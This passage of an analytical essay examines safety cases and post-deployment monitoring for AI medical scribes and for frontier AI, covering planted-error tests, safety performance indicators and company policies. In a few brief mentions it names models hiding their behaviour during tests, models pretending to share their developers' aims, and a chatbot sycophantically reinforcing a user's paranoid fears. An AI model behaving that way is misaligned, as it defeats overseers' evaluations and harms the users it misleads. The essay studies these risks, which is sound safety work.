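Rae replied to Leveson on the mailing list that researchers probably lack the resources to answer the largest question, which form of regulation works best. He proposed the smaller questions of whether writing the argument down helps or hinders reviewers in finding its weaknesses, and how much less reviewers notice if someone tells them that a system is probably safe. He also suggested that opponents in such a dispute should design the experiment together, so that neither side can dismiss the result.

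Researchers could run an experiment using an AI scribe whose weaknesses an audit has already identified. They would give teams the same information and randomly assign some to write a safety case, others to argue that the scribe is unsafe, and others to work through a checklist. Half the teams in each group would also get training, extra time and an independent challenger. The researchers would then count how many of the known weaknesses each team found.

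If Leveson's reading is right, teams writing safety cases will miss more weaknesses than the other teams even with all this help, whereas if Kelly's is right, good training and a capable challenger will remove most of the gap. If every team misses the same weaknesses, the most likely explanation is that the information they received could not have revealed them, and changing the form of the document would achieve little.

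Such an experiment is much more practical than comparing accident rates. If each reviewer looks for one planted flaw, about 170 reviewers in each group would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 50% from one of 65%. However, volunteers in an experiment don't risk losing a contract by reporting a flaw, as a supplier may, so researchers would also need to compare real safety cases for similar products, some written to win approval and others only for internal use.

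Habli, Alexander and Hawkins add that the answer may depend on the system. They suggest comparing a safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the standard documents for aircraft software. One of their hypotheses is that a clearer, more rigorous argument makes little difference for a conventional braking system but reduces accidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, safety cases would be most useful for new technology, where past accidents offer few rules to follow. A scribe's software is new in this sense, but people tended to stop checking reliable machines before it existed.

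Until someone runs such studies, the most reasonable position is close to Rae's. He thinks safety cases done properly should be at least as good as prescriptive rules, but he doubts that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently does them properly. He compares them to a car that is very safe below 40 miles per hour. If everyone drives it at 50, its defenders at some point have to stop calling it safe.

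The supplier of an AI scribe makes the same mistake when it says the scribe is safe as long as doctors read every note. Hurried authors, absent staff and reviewers who don't read can be expected whenever safety cases are used, so a regulator that requires safety cases should plan for them. For instance, it could refuse to accept training records as evidence that doctors check their notes.

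## Keeping the argument true after deployment

Even after a strict regulator accepts an AI scribe's safety case, doctors may stop working the way it describes. The Ministry of Defence expects a safety case to cover a system's whole life, so someone has to notice when a claim in the case stops being true.

In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a set of slides by researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) summarise the traditional view among engineers that an organisation writes a safety argument to get a system approved and should seldom need to update it. On this view, if the argument does need updating, it was invalid to begin with. That may be fair for a bridge, but doctors' habits can change even if the argument's author made no mistake.

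Updating a safety case is also laborious. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change makes many others necessary, and poor documentation makes them hard to find. If the group of GP practices books 25 patients per doctor instead of 20, the number of notes, the time for checking each one, and the value of every earlier audit all change.

### Why assumptions about people expire sooner

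Assumptions about hardware can be badly wrong too. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, gives the example of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, which were assumed to have one problem in 10 million flight hours but had two in the first 52,000. That estimate was probably wrong from the first flight, though, and better testing might have exposed the error.

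Hardware that starts out as described usually changes through wear, which engineers can measure, or through modifications, which are recorded in work orders. After a long run of correct AI drafts, doctors may start to check them less, and no work order records that change. An annual review might be frequent enough for a pump but not for the way people use an AI system.

### Warning signs drawn from assumptions

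Leveson's remedy is to list the assumptions that safety depends on and look for signs that they are failing. These signs are called leading indicators because they should appear before an accident. For each indicator, the organisation records the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it no longer holds.

Leveson gives the example of NASA, which responded to the loss of *Columbia* by creating an independent authority to approve technical decisions. This assumed that engineers would bring their decisions to the authority. If approvals took too long, engineers might start to work around it, so rising approval times would be a leading indicator. Somebody would be assigned to collect the times, and a significant rise would trigger a review. A similar assumption for the scribe is that doctors have two minutes to check each note. A practice could look at its appointment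 book every week and restore the two minutes if they had disappeared.

Leveson chooses which assumptions to monitor by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's life, not how probable that is. This test suits human behaviour, for which nobody has reliable probabilities, but it could produce a very long list. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the shuttle before it lost *Columbia*, and none of them helped to predict the accident. Leveson's analysis of the new authority listed 250 risks, but most needed no continual monitoring.

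Some evidence suggests that the approach finds useful warning signs. Dokas and colleagues tried a version of it at a drinking water plant and identified 43 signs, only six of which the operators were already using. The plant adopted 14 of the signs, which shows that the staff thought they were worth watching, but not that watching them prevented any accidents.

An indicator is useless if nobody has to act on it. When two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the safety arrangements assumed that two controllers would be on duty and that airlines trained pilots to obey the onboard collision warning over a controller's instructions. According to Leveson, the control centre had been running night shifts with fewer than two controllers for a while, and one of the airlines had not given the training for a long time. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking these assumptions,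 or whoever was responsible wasn't doing it.

People can also make an indicator useless by loosening its threshold. When staff at the Bhopal chemical plant turned off the refrigeration for its toxic gas, they also raised the alarm's temperature threshold, which removed the early warning. A medical practice could do the same by lowering its target for correcting errors to 60% because that seems more realistic. Leveson recommends writing the response in advance and perhaps giving responsibility to an independent organisation, so that the people under pressure to keep going don't decide whether to stop.

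### Tying a measurement to a claim

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators, or SPIs. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, explain that an SPI needs a measurement, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. "The camera misses 1% of pedestrians" is not an SPI, because it lacks a limit on how many the camera may miss before the car is unsafe. Once someone sets that limit and attaches it to a claim, crossing it means the claim is false and the safety case needs attention.

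When the main claim is that a car will not hit pedestrians, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests monitoring a lesser claim, that the car stays at least a metre away from them. If one car often gets closer than that, it may have a dirty sensor. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably at fault. The same distinction helps with an AI scribe. One doctor who misses many of its errors may need help, but if most of the doctors do, the practice should look at its appointment schedule.

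UL 4600 does not let a manufacturer rely only on lagging indicators, such as crashes, which show a problem after the harm. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, describe what should happen when an SPI crosses its threshold. The operations, safety and development teams, with responsibilities defined in advance, look for the root cause. They may then correct the safety case, update the software or restrict the cars, for example by lowering their speed or grounding the fleet.

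A safety performance indicator (SPI) that stays within its threshold is weaker evidence than one that breaches it because, as Ratiu and colleagues point out, the claim it monitors can still be false. They propose "meta-SPIs" to check whether the monitoring itself is working. One would show that losses were occurring without any warning from lower-level SPIs. Another would show that new violations were arriving before staff had finished analysing the old ones.

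SPIs can also reveal a problem that a second safeguard is hiding. In *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics*, Koopman (2020) imagines a car with two computers, one of which crashes every ten minutes. The passengers notice nothing because the other computer takes over, but sooner or later both will fail together. A pharmacist who catches wrong doses in a scribe's notes is a similar backup. If the safety case assumes the pharmacist will catch two wrong doses a month and the pharmacist is catching ten, the doctors are probably missing more errors than the safety case allows, even if no patient has been harmed.

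### Safety cases that update with the data

Denney, Pai and Habli took this further in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), which proposed connecting the argument to data from the working system. Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describes a cycle with four stages:

1. **Identify** the uncertain parts of the argument and the variables that bear on them.
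2. **Monitor** those variables.
3. **Analyse** whether they have crossed a threshold, and update confidence in the claims.
4. **Respond**, by changing the system, the argument or both.

Update rules determine what happens when new data comes in. In one of Habli's examples, the argument relies on air traffic staying below a certain density. If traffic reaches that density, software removes the parts that depend on this assumption. In another, if confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, the software gives an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Carlan et al., 2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI, using SPIs and partly automated checks to keep a developer's argument consistent with its model.

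The slides by Denney and colleagues include a rule for updating probabilities that shows how human behaviour can cause trouble. Suppose the doctors missed 80 of 400 errors, or 20%, in tests before launch. Under the rule, the estimate can stay the same if they miss no more than 20 of the next 100 errors. If they miss 50, combining the old and new results raises the estimate to (80 + 50) / (400 + 100), or 26%.

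The improved scribe produces 250 faulty drafts a week. A miss rate of 26% would let 65 errors into the record, which is within the group's limit of 100, but the doctors are now missing 50%, which lets in 125. According to the slides, a group should improve a safeguard or accept the risk when risk has risen but remains below the target, and stop operation when it has passed the target. If the group relied on the combined figure of 26%, it would improve a safeguard or accept the risk when it should stop operation. The rule also raises the allowance for the next 100 errors to 26.

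Combining the results makes sense when an event's probability stays constant, which the slides treat as the ideal. For people who may be changing, the group should give recent results more weight or compare them directly with the results at launch. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) likewise recommends that operators compare current risk with the originally approved level, because a long run without accidents can hide a gradual increase.

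Dynamic safety cases are still mostly a proposal. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that work alongside people, says that practical applications "remain scarce". Dynamic safety cases may be harder to use in a clinic than in an aircraft, which can report its position many times a second. A clinic's software can report what doctors click and type, but not whether they compared the draft with what the patient said.

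### A test with planted errors

The group could measure doctors' checking more directly by planting errors in simulated notes and counting how many the doctors correct. Each doctor would watch a recorded consultation, then read and sign a draft note of it. The doctor would need the recording to notice anything missing from the note.

Suppose the doctors catch 80% of the errors at launch and the group wants to detect a fall to 60%, which at the scribe's original error rate would let 200 errors a week into the record, twice the limit. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of planted errors needed in each period:

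*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.8, *p*₂ is 0.6 and *p̄* is their average, 0.7. The 1.96 gives a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 81.1, so the group needs 82 planted errors in each period.

If every simulated note contained an error, doctors would soon learn to expect one. With an error in every fourth note, the test needs 328 notes to include 82 errors. At 12 minutes for each recording and note, that is about 66 hours, or 40 minutes for each of the group's 100 doctors. At the scribe's real rate of one faulty draft in 20, each doctor would need more than three hours. The group should also spread the errors among many doctors, because if only four doctors received all 82, the results would mostly reflect those four.

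An audit would have to review about 1,640 real notes to find 82 faulty drafts, and more as the scribe improved, whereas the planted-error test would stay the same size.

The group could write the indicator into its safety case like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Doctors correct at least 80% of significant errors before signing |
| Measurement | Share of 82 planted errors that doctors correct |
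| Timing | Every three months, and after a software update or a change in appointment length |
| Trigger for review | 54 or fewer corrected, if doctors corrected 66 in the test at launch |
| Response | Restore two minutes of checking time per note and repeat the test; suspend the scribe if the result is still low |
| Responsibility | The clinical safety officer runs the test; a partner who does not set the schedule decides on the response |

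Each test should always be compared with the test at launch. If the catch rate fell by three points every quarter, consecutive tests would look similar, but after seven quarters the rate would have fallen from 80% to 59%.

A test of this size still misses a fall to 60% one time in five. It would detect a fall to 70% only about three times in ten, even though the group would then be letting through 150 errors a week. Detecting the smaller fall 80% of the time would take 294 planted errors in each period. Frequent testing also brings false alarms. With seven tests after the first, the chance of at least one apparent fall when nothing has changed could be as high as 16%.

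Doctors' extra care during a test matters less if it raises the score by the same amount each time, because the group can still detect a change. A falling score would therefore be a serious warning, while a steady one would be only mildly reassuring. Planting errors in real notes would test doctors in more normal conditions, but the group would have to be certain of removing every error before it affected a patient.

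### Why easier measures mislead

The time a doctor takes to sign a note doesn't reliably show whether the doctor read it. A note may stay open for ten minutes because the doctor is reading it or because the doctor is examining the next patient. If managers set a minimum time, doctors can meet it by leaving notes open while they do something else. Practices will still be tempted to use signing times and other figures their software already collects, such as how much doctors edit a note.

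Even if doctors never edited notes for style or billing, a drop in edits could mean either that the scribe is making fewer errors or that doctors are catching fewer of them. At launch, the group's doctors correct 400 of 500 errors a week. Suppose corrections later fall to 200 a week. If the scribe has improved and now makes 250 errors, doctors are still correcting 80% of them and only 50 reach the record. If the scribe still makes 500 errors, doctors are correcting 40% of them and 300 reach the record.

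These measures can still reveal a problem, though they can't rule one out. Nobody can read a 400-word note in five seconds, so if doctors at a practice often sign that quickly, some notes are going unread. A sudden drop in signing times would also be a good reason to run the next planted-error test sooner.

### Who holds the data

UL 4600 suits a manufacturer whose cars send data back to it. With a scribe, the supplier and the practice each have only part of the information they need. In the earlier formula, the number of errors reaching the record is *N* × *e* × *m*. The practice knows the number of notes, *N*, and when the appointments change, and it can test the miss rate, *m*. The supplier knows when the software changes and is better placed to measure the error rate of the drafts, *e*, across many customers. Unless their contract requires them to share this information, neither can monitor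 the claim properly, and each may assume that the other is doing so.

Sharing would also help practices that are too small to run the test alone. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* reports that the NHS in the Midlands has bought one company's scribe for all 1,239 of its GP practices and for 15 hospital and community trusts. If every practice tested a doctor on one planted error each quarter, the region would have far more than the 294 test results it needs to detect a fall to 70%. However, the regional average could conceal a practice where nobody reads the notes.

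A software update makes old measurements harder to interpret, because the remaining errors may be different in kind. UL 4600 requires manufacturers to record which version each measurement came from and to consider whether an update calls for different SPIs. For the scribe, the group could use two sets of planted errors. One would keep the same mix from test to test, to show whether the doctors' checking had changed. The other would copy the current version's mistakes, to show how many errors were likely to get through now. However, if the supplier releases an update every fortnight, the version will change several times between quarterly tests.

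### Hazards that nobody is counting

Every indicator is based on a claim or assumption that somebody wrote down. If nobody has thought that managers might use the scribe's transcripts to appraise doctors, nobody will measure how often they do. Koopman suggests recording how often something happens that the designers did not anticipate. If such surprises occur every hour during testing, they will probably continue at about that rate after launch. A practice could keep a similar log and investigate, for example, the first time a doctor switches the scribe off for a difficult conversation. A falling count would indicate fewer surprises only if people were still looking for them.

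Habli notes that, according to almost all theories of safety, accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information usually exists but is hard to find, complicated to analyse or low on someone's list of priorities. Incident reports ought to help bring that information together. In summer 2026 England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) opened an investigation into AI scribes in hospitals, partly because it doubts that incident reports are doing this. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are "not yet mature enough" to give confidence that emerging risks are coming to light.

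This doubt is well founded when the hazard is that people fail to notice errors. A doctor who signs a note without reading it has no error to report, so when doctors check less, errors in the record can rise while reports fall. Even if staff keep reporting the same share of errors, there may be too few reports to reveal a change. Suppose they report one in 50 of the errors that reach the group's records. If errors doubled from 100 a week to 200, average reports would rise from two a week to four, which could easily look like chance for several weeks.

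HSSIB will examine how AI scribes have harmed or could harm patients, and who people think is accountable for safety, locally and nationally. It has invited patients, families and staff to contribute, which may bring in cases that were never reported as incidents. The investigation covers acute adult hospital care, so it may miss problems specific to general practice.

HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027. A national commission on regulating AI in healthcare published its final recommendations on 10 September 2026. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB welcomes the commission's call for regulation throughout a product's life, with responsibility shared between developers, healthcare providers and regulators. The commission also wants the MHRA to advise manufacturers on how to account for human factors when designing and testing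 AI devices. The MHRA does not class most basic scribes as medical devices, so their suppliers could reasonably conclude that this advice is not meant for them.

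## Safety cases for general-purpose AI

The company that sells an AI scribe may not have made the model inside it. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI applications often depend on large language models that another company maintains and can change without notice. The same model might draft clinical notes, mark essays, answer letters for a benefits office and keep a lonely teenager company.

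The definition of a safety case is hard to apply to general-purpose AI, because the model's developer has no single application, group of users or setting to argue about. The errors that count as serious, and the people who have to catch them, differ from one use to the next.

In GSN, the developer would have to describe the AI's use in the context node. If it wrote "drafting clinical notes for doctors to check", the argument would not cover the essay or the teenager. Writing "any task that any user chooses" would cover everything, but no realistic set of tests could support the argument. If the developer sorted all use into 20 kinds of task, 10 kinds of user and 5 kinds of setting, running the test with 82 planted errors in each of the 1,000 combinations would take 82,000 planted errors every quarter.

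In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) mostly choose a wide deployment context, because they expect that models will typically be released to many people who use them in open-ended ways. They concede that nobody can assess every risk scenario individually, and suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead.

### From proposals to company policy

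Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues published one of the earliest detailed proposals, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, in March 2024. They describe four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the system reliably behaves well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. They expect developers to move through these arguments in that order as systems become more powerful.

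Buhl and colleagues focused more on how institutions would use a safety case. In their scheme, the developer writes it, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides whether to release the model. They expected developers to argue in early safety cases that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, because companies were already testing for these. They thought this argument would fail once models acquired such capabilities.

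The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then began to produce examples. Some are templates, such as one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Others are sketches, which work out part of a safety case in detail, even if some of the details are guesses. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* warned readers not to expect high confidence from the 2024 sketches. UK AISI's alignment team uses sketches to find gaps in current methods that researchers can work on, rather than to approve a product.

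In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it would put a model with certain dangerous capabilities on general release only if a company governance body approved the model's safety case. That September, the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Anthropic has moved away from such a commitment. On 10 February 2026, it noted that its policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model could do a certain amount of AI research. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company no longer commits to producing such a case, but recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" at a similar threshold. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models and explain its decisions to proceed.

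### Harms that never become an event

Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as "large-scale devastation", for example "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Buhl and colleagues set a higher threshold of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. An allergy missing from one patient's notes falls far short of both definitions.

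Many small harms can add up, but these definitions are poorly suited to counting the total. Suppose doctors around the world sign a billion AI-drafted notes a year, and one in ten million contributes to a death. That would be 100 deaths a year, in 100 different places, with no single event to investigate. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For an event that kills exactly 1,000, that equals 0.0001 expected deaths a year. The notes in this example would contribute to a million times as many deaths, and the model could still meet the limit.

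Capability tests would probably also miss an error such as an AI medical scribe dropping the word "no" from a patient's notes. To argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm, a developer shows that it fails at tasks such as helping to make a weapon, but a scribe can drop a word without having any dangerous capability. A weaker model might make this error more often, and doctors might be less likely to notice it when a stronger model makes it.

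Timing is another difficulty. Both proposals focus on a company's decision to deploy a model, but users form their habits after deployment. Clymer and colleagues limit their argument to a "deployment window", after which a regulator would have to reassess the system. But if the window is a year, the doctors in the medical practice will have stopped reading their notes six months before the reassessment.

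Safety cases could still include hazards of use. Clymer and colleagues say that other people could write safety cases about non-catastrophic harms, such as bias, and they want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that safety cases may need arguments about the "diffuse effects of widespread use", but they leave those arguments out because the companies' own safety frameworks focus on capabilities.

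### The case for a narrow scope

Leaving out everyday harms is a deliberate and defensible choice. If an event could kill all eight billion people alive, a one in ten million chance of it each year means 800 expected deaths a year, eight times as many as in the example of the notes. Nobody would be left to learn from the accident, either. A team that can write only one safety case could sensibly write it about this kind of risk.

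Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and that the company's usage policy and societal impacts research deal with other concerns. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly covers only severe risks and says it supplements the company's other safety practices.

The people who deploy a model also know things that its developer doesn't. A practice manager, for example, can see how long appointments last and who is off sick. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a survey of specialists' views, quotes an anonymous expert who thought it might be easier to make safety claims about the system around an AI than about the AI itself, but that the developer would find this difficult.

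This defence works only if somebody else addresses the remaining harms. A usage policy limits what people may do with a model, but a doctor who trusts a draft too much has probably not broken it.

### Testing the finished model is not enough

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Much of the work on frontier AI concerns whether a finished model is safe to release, rather than the system's whole life. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash during testing.

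This is also why they worry about "paper safety". A safety case is supposed to report how a developer found hazards and reduced risks. A developer that skips that process and gathers favourable test results at the end can produce a convincing document without making anything safer. They also object that some AISI researchers seem to treat arguments about organisational culture as relevant only to less capable systems. They argue that more capable systems need a safe organisation around them even more.

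The criticism is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who call the safety case "a living document" and want developers to track measurements after release. For instance, if the argument depends on a model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should check the actual rate. Feakins and colleagues accept that Buhl et al.'s paper discusses this, but think the discussion is too brief. The proposal for dynamic safety cases takes this kind of tracking further.

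Their remedy would only partly address hazards of use. Many of the extra steps they want come before release, such as removing information about weapons from the training data. Their example, a GSN argument that a model will not have a "catastrophic impact", covers weapons and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. A developer could follow it faithfully, including the branch on monitoring after release, without checking whether doctors read their notes.

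### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more sceptical. The survey quotes him as saying that writing a safety case "seems like it would have bad epistemic effects on researchers", meaning that trying to argue that a model is safe would make them worse at working out what is true. Leveson makes a similar argument about confirmation bias.

He also worries that researchers may design tests that would support a safety case if the results were good, but would not change anyone's actions if the results were bad. He doubts that companies could produce strong safety cases if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, or that they would slow down voluntarily if they couldn't. He would therefore prefer companies to publish reports on the risks they find.

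Clymer now partly agrees, and said in response to the survey that risk reports are the better approach for the near term and that publishing a full safety case is more work than it is worth. But Clymer still finds it useful to think about how to write one. Doing so drew attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen when millions of people use a system.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, so Greenblatt is criticising the version that AI researchers have adopted. This only partly answers him, because the Nimrod's safety case came out of traditional safety engineering and its authors still assumed that the aircraft was safe.

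A risk report has one clear advantage for hazards of use, because a company can write "users seem to check less each month, and we don't know by how much" without having to conclude that this is acceptable. However, Anthropic's Risk Reports are part of a policy on catastrophic risk, so changing the type of document has not by itself extended coverage to everyday use. Williams and Freund also point out that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that outside review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

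### Joining the model to the workplace

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument, by Habli and colleagues, includes everyday use in the safety case. It connects several smaller arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). For a scribe built on a general-purpose model, it would have three main levels.

The ethical argument is at the top. Its author has to show that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's freedom to decide for themselves are fairly distributed among everyone affected, with no group carrying only the risk. An AI scribe saves the doctor time, but the patient bears the consequences of a wrong note, so the author would need to show what patients gain.

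The next level down is the system argument, which covers the scribe in the setting where people use it. Habli and colleagues include staffing and relying on AI too much or too little at this level. A claim such as "doctors correct at least 80% of significant errors" belongs here.

The model argument supports the system argument. For a general-purpose model, the model argument concerns capabilities that would be worrying in any setting, such as the ability to hide its behaviour during tests. One model argument could support the system arguments of many products.

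Habli and colleagues want readers to be able to trace a hazard from one level to another, as in their example of a sepsis system. At first, the system recommended sudden large changes in the dose of a blood pressure drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers reduced this to 8% by changing how they trained the model, which was possible because the hazard lay in the model's recommendations. Retraining an AI scribe won't give doctors more time to read its notes, although the developer could help by making the scribe highlight the passages most likely to be wrong.

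The BIG Argument is a template that safety case writers fill in. It includes a place for the claim about doctors' checking, but someone still has to find evidence for that claim in each workplace. Habli and colleagues say the field urgently needs case studies.

Lee and colleagues offer more help with writing safety cases. They reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence into types. From these they built templates that lay out the whole chain from claim to evidence, and patterns for recurring problems with AI. They stress that instructions, connected tools and users' workflows affect how a model behaves, so nobody can judge its safety apart from the system around it.

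One of their patterns applies when there is no agreed standard of correctness. The safety case's author argues instead that the new system is no worse than the old one. Suppose the group of GP practices found that 1.5% of the notes its doctors used to type themselves contained a significant error, or 150 in 10,000. A scribe that let 125 errors a week into the record would pass this comparison but exceed the group's limit of 100. The comparison is useful because it allows for the mistakes doctors already made. But the group would need to have measured the errors in the old notes, and it could accept a poor standard because it was used to it.

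Lee and colleagues try out their approach on a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders. The example shows how to use the templates, but it doesn't show that they help authors find more hazards.

### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

If nobody can write a single safety case for every use of a general-purpose AI, the developer could state its assumptions and each deployer could support them with evidence. The supplier of an AI scribe and a GP practice would divide the work this way.

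| The developer assumes | The GP group shows | The developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| A trained person corrects most significant errors | Results of a planted-error test | A list of the model's commonest errors |
| Staff have time to check | Two minutes per note in the appointment book | The time a careful check took in its trials |
| Nobody puts the output to a new use without assessing it | Records of who can open the transcripts | A list of the uses it has tested |
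| Staff repeat the tests after an update | A dated result for each version | Notice before each update |

If a separate company sells the scribe, it would have to pass this information in both directions.

Clymer and colleagues have a similar step, in which developers must justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that companies with access to a model will follow its terms of service. The justification is important because a developer that only states an assumption has passed the hazard to its customers, and won't learn whether the assumption is true unless they report back.

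Reports from only some deployers may not show how many check properly. Suppose a developer has 1,000 deployers, 300 of them send in test results, and 270 of those pass. The share of all deployers that check properly could be anywhere from 27% to 97%, because the developer knows nothing about the other 700. The 90% pass rate may overstate the true share, since the deployers that didn't run the test probably have the least time for checking.

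Some hazards also arise from the way different deployers' uses of a model combine. For example, a GP practice might use a model to draft referral letters, and a hospital might use the same model to summarise them. In its safety case, each organisation treats the other's staff as a backup. If the staff on each side independently miss 20% of serious errors, only 4% get past both. But if the model words its mistakes in a way that both sides find convincing, they may miss the same ones, and the figure could be close to 20%. Neither organisation would see this in its own tests, but the developer might, because both are its customers.

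### When there is no deployer in between

A consumer chatbot doesn't fit this arrangement because there is no employer between the developer and the user. Nobody trains users, gives them time to check the output or tests how many errors they catch. A safety case that assumes a trained person corrects the output would be relying on the user, who may know nothing about the subject and whose growing trust in the chatbot is the hazard.

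Some possible harms also have no obvious error to correct. Feakins and colleagues say that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could amplify bias or cause psychological harm, and that some definitions used in frontier safety cases leave such harms out. Suppose a man suspects that his coworkers are plotting against him and asks a chatbot about it every night for three months. Each reply is sympathetic and agrees with him slightly. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with any single reply, but by the end the man is certain of the plot and has stopped going to work.

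The developer could try to exclude dangerous uses from the safety case. Buhl and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example of a use that a safety case might not cover, and add that the developer may then have to explain how it will prevent that use. Preventing a use is difficult for a popular chatbot. If people have 100 million conversations a week and 1% of them ask for a diagnosis, a filter that stops 95% of these requests still lets through 50,000 a week that the safety case does not cover.

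Consumer chatbots can also undermine safety cases in workplaces. A doctor who is running late might paste a patient's history into a personal chatbot account and ask for a referral letter. The practice never chose to deploy the chatbot, so it has no safety case for this use and may not know about it.

The most practical answer is for the chatbot's developer to also do the deployer's share of the work. In some ways it is better placed to do this than a GP practice, because it can study how conversations change over months and compare versions of the model on large groups of users. It could, for example, claim that the chatbot agrees with users' unsupported fears no more often in the third month than in the first. Reviewers could test this on a sample of long conversations, if users consented. The developer would still not see whether someone had stopped taking their medicine, so it would also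 need complaints, surveys and reports from doctors.

The same company would then make the assumptions, collect the evidence and earn money from the result. A GP practice at least has its own reasons to question what a supplier tells it. Without a customer in that position, an outside reviewer would need access to the usage data and the power to delay a release.
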